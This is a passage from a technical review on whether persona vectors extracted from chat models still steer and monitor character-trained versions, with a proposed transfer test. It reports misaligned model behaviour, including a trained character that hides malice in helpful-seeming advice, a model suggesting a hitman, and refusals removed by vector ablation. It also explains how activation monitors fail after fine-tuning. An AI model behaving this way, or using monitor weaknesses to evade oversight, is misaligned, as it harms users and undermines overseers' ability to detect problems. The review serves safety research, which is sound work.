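This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B. By this formula, nearly all the decline happens between 7B and 13B, and steering would hardly weaken in larger models. The formula is weak evidence, though, because it has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only three models. Ali and colleagues tried every layer but do not describe a search over steering strengths, so the larger models may have needed stronger steering.

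Other results are evidence against size as the cause. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trains a small change to a model's weights to make it more or less honest, then scores it on how many of its choices in moral dilemmas change as intended, with penalties for changes in the wrong direction and on unrelated questions. With the default settings, the score fell from 38.7 for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 5.5 for the 4B version. After more tuning, the 12B version reached 43.9, while Llama-3.1-8B never got above 9.4. Clark concludes that the apparent effect of size probably reflects how much effort went into tuning each model.

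Those are the best results from exploratory runs, and results typically varied by 5 to 7 points between random seeds. The method also changes weights instead of adding a vector. But model size is hard to use as an explanation for the order of the results, since the smaller model was more resistant. Clark names architecture, training data and post-training as possible reasons.

In Billa's experiments, steering improved with size. He tested five Pythia base models, which have had no post-training and range from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The number of concepts he could steer rose from 5 of 23 in the smallest model to 9 in the largest, and the average effect more than tripled, though that number and the measure he uses to predict steering both levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters. If steering gets easier with size in base models and harder in chat models, post-training would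 be an obvious possible explanation. But the two groups of studies used different tasks and methods, and the Pythia models are much smaller than the largest chat models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of their five models, but it also came from a later release than Llama-3.1-8B, and the other three belong to a different family. They also steered it earlier, 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% in the other models. Steering earlier leaves more layers in which the model could compensate.

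The cleanest comparison would apply two or more post-training recipes to each size of one pretrained model. Clark comes closest, with seven OLMo-3 models. Safety-focused training reduced the effect of steering in these models, while reasoning-focused training preserved it. He leaves a systematic study to future work. Until there is one, a developer who finds that a vector works less well on a large, heavily trained assistant than on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can't confidently attribute the difference to either size or training.

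## What character training changes in an assistant

An AI lab's assistant differs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in size, training data and much else, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of character training. *Open Character Training* largely avoids this problem. Maiya and colleagues trained each of three ordinary chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) towards 11 different characters, then compared the results with the original models.

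### From a constitution to a trained character

The procedure starts with a constitution, here a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. In the humorous character's constitution, the assistant says it brings levity to serious subjects and jokes about its own imperfections. Other characters are sarcastic, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, poetic and sycophantic. Three others concern values more than manner. "Flourishing" tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, "loving" offers the kind support described earlier, and "misaligned" hides malice in advice that looks helpful.

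The first training stage uses DPO. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of prompts in character. The student, the model being trained, answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then treats the teacher's response as the better one in each pair. Some prompts come from a general dataset, and the researchers added others that let the model act on a particular statement in the constitution. They leave the system prompt out of the training data, so the student learns to behave this way without being instructed to.

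The main part of the loss for each pair is

loss = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

Δ⁺ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the teacher's response, and Δ⁻ is the same for the student's original response. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start, both changes are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the teacher's response by 5 and lowers that of the student's by 15, the difference is 20. Multiplying by β gives 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13. In this example, most of the drop in loss comes from making the student's old answer less likely. This stage can therefore push a model away from its former default as well as towards the new character.

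In the second stage, the model generates its own training data. It writes 10,000 reflections on itself, 1,000 for each of ten prompts, such as a request for a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also generates 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 transcripts adds details that the constitution doesn't contain. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

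### How the trained models behave

Models often describe their own personality unreliably, so Maiya and colleagues measured which traits a model chooses to show. They gave the model a system prompt with two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 of these choices among about 150 traits to compute Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. A trait that leads another by 200 points is expected to be chosen over it about 76% of the time.

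Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The scores also spread out, so the models had stronger preferences for and against particular traits. Traits opposed to a constitution fell in the rankings, although the constitutions focus on the behaviour the researchers wanted.

The rise to 0.87 was measured for one constitution. All three students learned from the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which also served as the judge, so some of the agreement could come from imitating it. A shared ranking also does not mean that the models' persona vectors became more alike.

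The choice of constitution also affects how much training can change the model. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers trained a 7B model on constitutions with different ethical outlooks and measured how much more each constitution raised agreement with its own outlook than with the other three. When the training covered a narrow range of topics, the difference was 37.5 percentage points for a constitution about duties and 33.9 for one about consequences, but only 3.4 for one about virtue. The original model already agreed with the virtue outlook 93% of the time, which left little room for an increase. An assistant trained towards traits it already had might likewise change little internally.

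To test how well models stayed in character, Maiya and colleagues gave them 500 new prompts, each with one of eight added instructions, such as to stop role-playing or to use a neutral tone. They then used a classifier to identify which of the 11 characters had produced each response. The classifier performed best on the character-trained models. Models given their character only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant.

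In a second test, the original chat model answered the first message, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score for that response, where 1 is perfect. The other rows show how often a judge found the character-trained model's responses more coherent than those from another method.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
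|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In character after DPO only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after both stages (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompts | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The introspective transcripts clearly help. On Gemma, though, character training produces responses hardly more coherent than a system prompt does, since the 56.5% result has a standard error of 6.2 points.

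Maiya and colleagues interpret the robustness as a sign that the character has become the assistant's default and is more than role-play. But a sarcastic assistant that stays sarcastic when a user asks for a neutral tone has failed to follow a reasonable request. Persona vector extraction relies on similar requests, because half of the responses come from a model told to avoid the trait. If those responses remain sarcastic, the two averages move closer together and the vector becomes shorter and noisier. The robustness therefore supports the earlier suspicion that a firmly trained assistant follows trait instructions less readily, but only indirectly, because the eight instructions asked for neutrality in the user's message, whereas extraction uses detailed system prompts.

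Trained characters may also express a trait more subtly than the responses used to extract a typical vector. When a user complained about their husband, a GPT-4o model with emergent misalignment suggested hiring a hitman, while the misaligned Llama from *Open Character Training* sympathised and asked what made the marriage feel suffocating. A vector extracted from openly malicious answers might detect the hitman suggestion but miss the Llama's reply. Maiya and colleagues call this difference anecdotal, but it is a good reason to test a vector on the trained model's own style of misbehaviour.

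They also tested three characters on five benchmarks and concluded that character training has little effect on general ability, except for the misaligned character. On Llama, that character lowered accuracy on school science questions from 59.2% to 41.9%, perhaps because its constitution encourages subtly misleading answers. The conclusion fits Llama and Gemma reasonably well but not Qwen. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing character and 47.4% with the loving one, while its score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose from 59.5% to about 70% with both. The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. A fall on TruthfulQA is particularly odd for a character meant to tell hard truths. Even a benign constitution can therefore change behaviour its writers did not mention, and a developer might mistake that change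 for an effect of steering.

### Steering as a rival method

Maiya and colleagues also tried to produce the same characters by steering the original chat models. They repeatedly gave each model the prompt "please talk about anything", with and without the full constitution in its system prompt. They then took the main direction of variation among the differences in activations between the two conditions, and added it to the middle three-quarters of the model's layers while the model answered the test prompts.

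This differs in several ways from the persona-vector method. The positive instruction is a whole constitution, so one vector has to represent about ten statements. The contrasting responses come from the model's default behaviour instead of an instruction to avoid the trait. The single prompt also suits some characters much better than others. It lets the model talk about anything but gives it no business plan or essay to praise, so the vector for the sycophantic character may be poor.

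Steering was fairly robust to the eight instructions on Llama and Gemma, much more so than system prompts, but it did badly on Qwen. It lost most of the coherence comparisons on all three models. In one example, Llama, steered toward the sarcastic character, answered a question about vaccines with long strings of hyphenated words in capitals.

The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand, using constants of 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They count this 750-fold range as a disadvantage of steering, since the same character-training pipeline worked on all three models. Scaling each vector to the typical size of the model's activations, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did, might have removed much of the difference. The researchers also report only one constant per model, although Bas and Novak found that the best strength varies between behaviours. The poor result on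 Qwen could come from a bad vector or an unsuitable strength.

Lambert, who co-wrote *Open Character Training*, says in his textbook that fine-tuning outperforms activation steering for character. That is a fair reading of this comparison, but the comparison doesn't show how well steering would do with filtered vectors for single traits, each with its own layer and coefficient, which would be a stronger alternative to fine-tuning.

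### The missing comparison

Maiya and colleagues steered only the original models, so even a stronger version of steering would not have answered the developer's question. The table shows which combinations they tested.

| Model that writes the response | No steering | Vector from the original model | Vector from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
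| Character-trained model | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Whether persona vectors transfer depends on the two untested combinations in the bottom row. Even if the character-trained model is far more robustly sarcastic than the steered one, the original model's sarcasm vector might work on the trained model exactly as before, or it might do nothing. Everything in the paper is consistent with both possibilities.

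Reading a trait from the assistant's activations is just as uncertain. In the three-number example, the unit vector for sycophancy was (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the one for warmth was (0, 0, 1). If training towards the loving character moves the assistant's usual activations by (0, 0, 2), the change is entirely in warmth, but the projection onto the sycophancy vector still rises by 1.2, almost half the distance between flattering and candid responses in that example. A monitor built on the original model would show a large increase in sycophancy even if the assistant disagreed with users as often as before. This example is hypothetical, but the revealed preferences suggest a similar overlap. The flourishing constitution produced a character less focused on sycophancy than the loving one did, although both made the models less arrogant.

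### Measurements inside trained models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct test of whether a persona vector extracted from an ordinary chat model still steers a character-trained version of that model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* leaves to future work whether its map of traits survives fine-tuning. A laboratory may have run such a test internally, but the available studies cover related questions.

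Some evidence suggests that a persona vector can track a character as training instils it. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on data written in an evil character and projected the change in response activations onto a persona vector for evil. Examples that caused larger shifts along the vector were associated with stronger expression of the trait after fine-tuning. This is encouraging for using persona vectors to measure traits, but the training targeted the same trait that the vector represents. Measuring sycophancy in a model trained to be loving is harder, because the training targets something related to sycophancy rather than sycophancy itself.

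Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by leaving the trained model's activations out of the measurement. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes a "frozen reader", in which the original instruct model processes both its own responses and those of a fine-tuned version:

shift = (mean projection of new responses − mean projection of original responses) / standard deviation of original projections

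If the original responses have a mean projection of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the fine-tuned model's responses have a mean of 4, the shift is 0.5 standard deviations. Every activation comes from the same model, so the directions keep their meaning. The researchers warn that comparing checkpoints directly can also pick up changes in the "representational coordinates", which would make the same direction mean different things before and after training.

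The frozen reader measures whether the text has become more sycophantic by the original model's standard. It can't show whether the vector works inside the trained model. In one fine-tuned version, the sycophancy projection fell by only 0.02 standard deviations. That might mean sycophancy had hardly changed, but the vector was also a poor measure. It scored 0.57 at distinguishing cases where pushback was central from cases with none, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

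In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers trained 24 versions of the Qwen3-8B base model, each on a different trait. For each version, they measured how training changed the activations at layer 31, averaged over 50 neutral prompts. About 52% of the length of each change lay along a direction shared by all the versions.

This common movement makes unrelated traits look similar. If two changes each have length 1, with 0.52 along the common direction and their remaining parts at right angles to each other, their cosine similarity is 0.52² = 0.27. In the study, all 276 pairs had a positive cosine similarity, including pairs with opposite effects on behaviour, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources. Even after the researchers removed the common direction, the changes in these opposite pairs were no more opposed in direction than those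 in random pairs.

Much of the common direction could be the general change from a base model to a chat model, which the models that Maiya and colleagues trained would already have undergone. The researchers also used an earlier version of their dataset for this experiment. Even so, the result undermines the simple view that training a model to be candid moves it backwards along its flattery vector. A model can become more candid by moving in another direction, in which case a falling projection onto the flattery vector is not a reliable sign of less flattery.

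A trained character may also leave other internal representations mostly unchanged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to adopt a persona from another era. The fine-tuned models claimed the persona's identity 98.4% of the time. But in their activations, falsehoods from the persona's era moved only 0.05 towards the region that represents true statements, and the models defended those falsehoods 14.2% of the time. In models with emergent misalignment, falsehoods associated with historical evil moved by 0.28, and the models defended them 56% of the time.

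The two numbers come from different falsehoods as well as different training, so training alone may not explain the gap. The 0.05 is still notable because it shows that a model can express a persona very consistently with only a small change in what it represents as true. But truth is not a trait, so this doesn't settle whether the directions for sycophancy or malice also stay the same.

Some evidence suggests that vectors also transfer the other way, from a further-trained model back to the one it came from. Zeng and colleagues recovered a direction for evil in gpt-oss-20b from a related fine-tuned variant. When gpt-oss still refused, it did so in the reasoning it writes before an answer. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) reports that adding one extracted direction to Gemma 2 27B without moral-reward training reproduced about 83% of the gain in robustness to persona attacks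 that the training produced. These results are mildly encouraging because vectors from instruct models worked relatively poorly on base models in Sinii and colleagues' experiments. Neither the gpt-oss study nor the Gemma study tested an ordinary model's vector on a model with a trained character.

Trait vectors may become harder to use as independent measures once developers train with them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) extracted vectors for traits such as playful, poetic and acerbic, then used them to adjust the reward during post-training. A model trained this way could learn to raise its projection onto a vector without showing more of the trait, so the developer would need a behavioural test, as with preventative steering.

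### Emotion directions in Claude

The best-known measurements inside a proprietary assistant concern emotions. According to *World Properties without World Models* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that generalise across contexts and causally affect its outputs. They call these "functional emotions", without claiming that the model feels anything. To show that a direction represents an emotion and not just the word for it, they used stories whose writer was told not to use that word or its synonyms.

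*World Properties without World Models* challenges this part of the evidence. Its researchers repeated the protocol with static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context, and averaged the vectors of the words in each story. These averages were enough to identify the emotion, even on new topics and without the emotion word, because a frightening story still contains other words associated with fear. The original stories are not public, so the researchers had to use new ones, which means they tested the protocol and not Claude itself.

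This criticism does not apply to the steering results, because an average of word vectors has no outputs to steer. The Claude study therefore remains evidence that directions can influence behaviour in an assistant from a company that uses character training. It is relevant to whether the general method works on such an assistant, but not to whether a vector from another model would work on it. Emotions may also behave differently from lasting traits.

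The vocabulary problem also applies to persona vectors. A sycophancy vector could partly represent words such as "brilliant" and "remarkable", which a loving character may use sincerely. The vector would then give high readings on that character because of its vocabulary rather than any sycophancy.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic has said more about the aims of its character training than about its methods. It hoped to encourage traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness in Claude 3. Askell calls the self-ranking process described earlier a variant of Constitutional AI, which trains a model with written principles. The process uses no human-written data, but researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

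Anthropic's constitution has also changed, from a list of principles for comparing responses to a long text that explains the reasons behind those principles. The company released an updated version alongside Claude Opus 4.5. Lambert reports that Askell said the document guides supervised learning, and Lambert thinks other training stages probably use it too.

OpenAI has published its own document, the Model Spec, since 2024. According to Maiya and colleagues, it trains its models to align with the document. The Model Spec helps outsiders tell whether a particular behaviour is intentional, but it does not set out a training method. Lambert writes that character training was still largely unexplored in the public literature in mid-2026 and that its core trade-offs were unknown.

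The companies disclose enough to show that *Open Character Training* is only a partial substitute. Maiya and colleagues added a character to finished chat models, while Anthropic described its character training as part of the alignment fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. The constitutions Maiya and colleagues used have about ten lines each, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 64, which have about 524,000 parameters for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, or 3% as many as the matrix.

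Drake and Eberstadt's models moved in opposite directions along a misalignment vector depending on whether they were trained with an adapter or by full fine-tuning. So even if a vector from Llama 3.1 8B works on the loving version of that model, it might fail on a model whose developer trained all the weights.

The amount of training may matter too. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that a Gemma model needed more than about 2 million tokens of character training before it improved. Maiya and colleagues used roughly 14 million tokens per character across both stages, so their models may well be past a similar threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows how much character training commercial assistants receive, or whether the effects keep growing with more training.

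Outsiders can't answer this question by measuring commercial assistants, because companies usually offer them through an interface that returns text but not activations. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) tested only open models because its training method needs hidden states and gradients.

An outsider with access to the finished model's activations could extract a new vector. Isolating the effect of character training would also require the checkpoint from just before that training, which may not exist if the company mixes character data into several stages. For the small open models, the versions from before and after character training are both available, because the original chat models are public and Maiya and colleagues released their adapters for all 33 combinations of model and character, with restricted access to the risky ones.

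## How to test transfer to a character-trained model

A developer with a sycophancy vector from Llama 3.1 8B can download character-trained versions of that model and test whether the vector still works on them. The vector may be unchanged, meaning it works exactly as before and the developer can keep using it. It may be shifted, meaning it still points in the right direction, but the model's ordinary responses have moved along it and the model responds more or less strongly to steering, so the developer has to recalibrate. Or it may be replaced, meaning training has changed how the model represents the trait and the developer needs a new vector.

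### The case for each hypothesis

The best argument that character training leaves trait vectors unchanged comes from research on truthfulness. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's average activation on false statements from its average on true ones, then used the resulting vector to flip the model's verdict on new statements. On Meta's instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's vector worked about as well as the instruct model's own. Their effects differed by at most 0.04 on six sets of statements, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. Character training uses far less data than Meta's post-training did, so it might leave trait vectors just as intact. But it could well reward a change in how the model represents flattery, though not in how it represents whether Seattle is in France.

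A shifted vector is what one would expect if fine-tuning acts like adding a constant vector **b** to the residual stream, as some of the research on monitoring suggests. If **m**⁺ and **m**⁻ are the average activations for flattering and candid responses, both averages move together:

(**m**⁺ + **b**) − (**m**⁻ + **b**) = **m**⁺ − **m**⁻ = **v**

The persona vector stays the same, but every projection onto it changes by **b**·**v** / ‖**v**‖. The model's sensitivity to steering may also change, because the same steering vector is now added to different activations.

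Two findings are consistent with this. According to Du and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO reduces toxicity by learning offsets that bypass the model's toxic vectors without removing them. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared a model fine-tuned towards a personality with a model prompted to adopt it. The two models' activations had a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer, so training seems to produce roughly the same activations as prompting. But related models tend to have similar activations on the same text anyway, so 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks.

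The strongest evidence for replacement concerns refusal. Du and colleagues extracted refusal vectors from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B and used each on Meta's instruct version. They removed each vector's direction from the activations on 100 harmful requests and added the vector on 100 harmless ones.

| Source of the vector | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
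|---|---:|---:|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct version itself | 1% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 SFT version | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's vector hardly worked. Du and colleagues added each vector at its original length, so this one may have been too short to make the model refuse harmless requests. Length can't explain the failure on harmful requests, because that test removed the vector's direction, which has the same effect whatever the vector's length. But the base model itself refused only 21% of harmful requests, so it may not have had much of a refusal direction to extract.

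The Tulu 3 result bears more directly on differences in post-training. Meta's instruct model and Tulu 3 were post-trained separately from the same base model, yet a vector from one controlled the other fairly well. A direction may carry over when both models have learned the behaviour, and fail when only the target has. If so, an ordinary chat model's vector is most likely to fail for traits that the chat model barely has. Ordinary chat models do show sycophancy, which is a reason to expect their sycophancy vector to carry over at least partly.

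The hypotheses predict different results:

| Measurement | Unchanged | Shifted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two models' vectors | As high as noise allows | As high as noise allows, or slightly lower | Clearly lower |
| Source vector's effect on the target | Same as on the source | Different from the source, but close to that of the target's own vector | Close to that of a random vector |
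| Ordinary projections on the target | Same as on the source | Higher or lower | Poorly related to the trait |
| Preventative steering | Works at the old coefficient | Works after retuning | Works only with the target's own vector |

### A proposed test

The following test is a proposal. Its parts come from published methods, but nobody appears to have combined them for this purpose.

The source is the ordinary instruct model, and the targets are several of the characters that Maiya and colleagues trained from it. Four are useful for testing a sycophancy vector. The sycophantic character has the trait, the flourishing one opposes it, the loving one has something close to it, and the mathematical one, which is obsessed with logic and patterns, has little to do with it. If the vector works on the mathematical character but not on the other three, training on or near the trait probably caused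 the failures.

The developer also needs a control model trained the same way but without a character. GLM 4.5 Air would answer the same prompts with no constitution, and DPO would train the instruct model towards those answers, with the same adapter rank and number of steps. The resulting model would then write its 12,000 transcripts without a character to describe. Every character may have picked up some of GLM's ordinary manner, and this control would too.

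The developer extracts a vector from each model using the same instructions, questions, judge and filter. Each model writes its own responses, so the vectors can differ because the models write differently or because they represent the same text differently. To separate these causes, the developer also runs the source model's responses through the target model and computes a second target vector from those activations. If this second vector closely matches the source vector but the vector from the target's own responses doesn't, most of the difference comes from what the target writes.

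**Cosine similarity.** Noise lowers the cosine between two vectors even when their true directions are identical. To measure this effect, the developer splits the questions into two random halves, extracts a vector from each half in the same model, and computes the cosine between them. If this split-half cosine is *r*ₛ for the source model and *r*ₜ for the target, vectors from the two models should have a cosine of about √(*r*ₛ*r*ₜ) when the true directions are identical. For example, if *r*ₛ were 0.90 and *r*ₜ were 0.80, the expected cosine would be about 0.85, and an observed cosine of 0.60 would suggest a true cosine of about 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. The vectors compared between models must also come from half the questions, or the expected cosine will be too low.

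The other limit is chance, which is about ±1/√4,096, or 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far above chance but far below the ceiling, and reporting only one of these comparisons can make the result look good or bad.

Even with both limits, the cosine can't establish whether a vector transfers. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered models to mention in their written reasoning a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In Gemma 3 12B, vectors for three of the four kinds of hint had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82. But a vector from one set of questions worked on two other sets without aligning with the vectors from those sets.

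**Steering.** The developer steers each model with each vector, scaled to equal fractions of the steered model's typical activation length. The fractions should cover a range and include negative values. The developer also steers with random and shuffled vectors of the same length, to measure how much of the effect any vector of that length would produce. Mukherjee and colleagues used part of this design when they extracted vectors from a misaligned, fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added them to the original model at one layer after another.

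The main result is normalised transfer, which is the source vector's gain on the target model divided by the effect of the target's own vector. The source vector's effect on the source model is a less suitable denominator because it mixes the quality of the vector with the sensitivity of the model. Nguyen and colleagues found that sensitivity can matter more than vector quality. In Gemma 3 12B, steering raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on one set of questions and by 6 on another, and the effect depended mainly on the test questions rather than the questions used to make the vector.

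**Monitoring.** The developer projects the target's ordinary responses onto the source vector and checks whether the vector still separates the target's flattering responses from its candid ones. Both steps are necessary because a vector can stop detecting a trait that is still present in the activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with small adapters often causes this failure in monitors built for the original model. The signal usually remains, but the old direction no longer lines up with it. Realigning the activations sometimes repairs the monitor without new labelled examples.

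*Activation Oracles* (2025) offers some precedent for expecting a method for reading activations to still work after fine-tuning. It trains language models to explain an instruct model's activations, then uses these explainers on fine-tuned versions of that model with no further training. One of the paper's four models is Claude Haiku 3.5, so a company can run this kind of experiment on its own assistant.

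To test prevention, the developer fine-tunes the target model on sycophantic answers without steering, with the target's own vector, with the source model's vector, and with a random vector of equal length. The random vector is included in case steering during training reduces overfitting whatever its direction, a possibility that *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* raises about its own results. Three runs per condition make 12 runs at a single coefficient. The developer should also fine-tune the source model on the same data, with and without its own vector, to show how much prevention to expect.

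Testing one coefficient is unlikely to be enough. When Tang and colleagues used a hallucination vector during fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell to 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 but rose to 22.0% at 3. A developer who compared two vectors only at 3 could easily pick the wrong one. After removing the vector, the developer should measure sycophancy, performance on the intended task, refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, and whether the character is still there. Fine-tuning on new data could weaken the character with or without steering, so the developer should compare the steered runs with unsteered ones.

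### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Without steering, the source model scores 10 for sycophancy and the target scores 15. The source vector raises the source model's score by 60 points and the target's by 30. The target's own vector raises the target's score by 40 points. Random vectors change neither model's score by more than 3 points.

The normalised transfer is 30/40 = 0.75. The source vector has lost half its original effect, and this loss has two parts:

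30/60 = (40/60) × (30/40) = 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.5

The target's own vector has only two-thirds of the effect on the target that the source vector had on the source, so the target seems less sensitive to steering. The borrowed vector has 0.75 times the effect of the target's own vector. Of the 30 points lost, lower sensitivity accounts for 20 and the borrowed vector for 10.

This result favours a shifted vector. An unchanged one would have added about 60 points, and a replaced one would have done little better than a random vector. The 10-point shortfall suggests that the direction has also changed somewhat, but this is less certain. If each increase has a standard error of 4 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the normalised transfer is about 0.13. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 0.5 to 1, so the source vector might be nearly as good as the target's own.

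Suppose the developer also uses the source vector to monitor conversations. On the source model, the projections of ordinary responses have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An alarm at 3.0, two standard deviations above the mean, flags about 2% of ordinary responses. The table shows what the same alarm does on two character-trained models whose projections have the same standard deviation but a different mean.

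| Model | Mean projection | Ordinary responses flagged | Flagged after sycophancy raises the mean by 1.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Source | 2.0 | 2% | 50% |
| Loving character | 2.8 | 34% | 95% |
| Flourishing character | 1.2 | 0.02% | 5% |

The alarm goes off for a third of the loving character's ordinary responses, so staff will soon learn to ignore it. The failure is more serious for the flourishing character, because the alarm almost never goes off, even after a rise in sycophancy that would have flagged half of the source model's responses. Setting the threshold at 3.8 for the loving character and 2.2 for the flourishing one, which is two standard deviations above each model's own mean, restores the original rates.

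*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) supports this repair for classifiers that detect unwanted prompts. Resetting the threshold on known harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target. Estimating the threshold from live traffic is riskier, because the share of unwanted prompts can change and an attacker can manipulate it.

The developer still has to test the recalibrated alarm on flattering responses from the target model, because a correct false-alarm rate does not show that the alarm detects flattery. With a suitable threshold, a random direction would also flag 2% of ordinary responses.

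A monitor that measures change from the target model's own starting point corrects for a different mean but not a different spread. If ordinary variation is twice as large on the target, a threshold based on the source model's variation will cause too many false alarms.

### How the results can mislead

If the target is the sycophantic character and already scores 92, its own vector can add at most 8 points. An increase of 6 from the source vector would again give a normalised transfer of 0.75, but chance could easily produce it. A better test steers in both directions and uses the one in which the score has room to change. Reporting both results is useful where possible, since they can disagree. In Du and colleagues' experiment, adding the Tulu 3 vector worked almost as well as adding the instruct model's own, but removing it achieved only (98 − 36)/(98 − 1), or 64%, of the effect.

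If the target refuses to flatter on instruction, few of its flattering responses pass the filter, so its own vector is poor and the normalised transfer looks far too high. For example, the impoliteness vector from OLMo-3's SFT version barely worked on that model, so the base model's vector would have a normalised transfer of 8. The developer should report how many responses passed on each side and treat any value well above 1 as a sign of failed extraction. The developer can get around the refusal by running the source model's flattering responses through the target. They can also borrow a vector from a more compliant fine-tuned relative, as *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* did.

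The source vector may also seem to fail because the best layer has changed. Each model needs its own layer search, which should compare how well steering works at each layer, using questions kept out of the final test. Nguyen and colleagues instead chose layers by how accurately a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether a response would mention the hint. The classifier's accuracy was unrelated to how well steering worked on the one set of questions where they compared the two.

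Judges can reward tone over substance, and character training changes tone a lot. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, steering an instruct model against its sycophancy vector raised the share of cases in which it pushed back when it should have only from 16% to 20%. A vector built from examples of constructive pushback raised that share to 39%, but also raised unwarranted pushback from 1% to 5%. Alongside the judge's score, the developer should therefore count how often the model corrects users who are wrong and how often it contradicts users who are right.

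A second judge also helps, particularly when two vectors score similarly. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared malice vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories, the dialogue vector had the smallest average effect with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the largest with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Changing the judge barely altered the vectors themselves, so most of the reversal probably came from the scoring.

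Finally, any fine-tuning, with or without a character, might weaken the vector's effect. Comparing the character model with the control model, which has no character, tests this. If the normalised transfer is 0.75 on the loving character and 0.77 on the control, the character has little to do with the loss. If it is 0.75 on the character and 0.98 on the control, the character's training data are probably responsible. The same comparison applies to the projections, since training on GLM's ordinary answers could raise or lower them too.

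### What to reuse and what to measure again

The developer can reuse the trait description, contrasting instructions, questions, scoring rubric and fine-tuning data, because none of these depends on the model's activations. The old layer and steering strength are reasonable starting points for a search. If the only change is quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, an old monitor will probably still work. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* found that quantisation left monitors largely intact, though it recommends retesting them by default after any training that changes the weights.

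After character training, the developer should first count how many responses pass the filter, then compare the old vector's steering effect with that of a new one. If the old vector does well, it can serve as a fixed measure of the trait, but the developer still needs to set its coefficient and alarm threshold on the new model. Even when both vectors steer equally well, the developer should test monitoring and prevention separately. The side effects of prevention depend on what else the model has learned, including the character the developer wants to keep.
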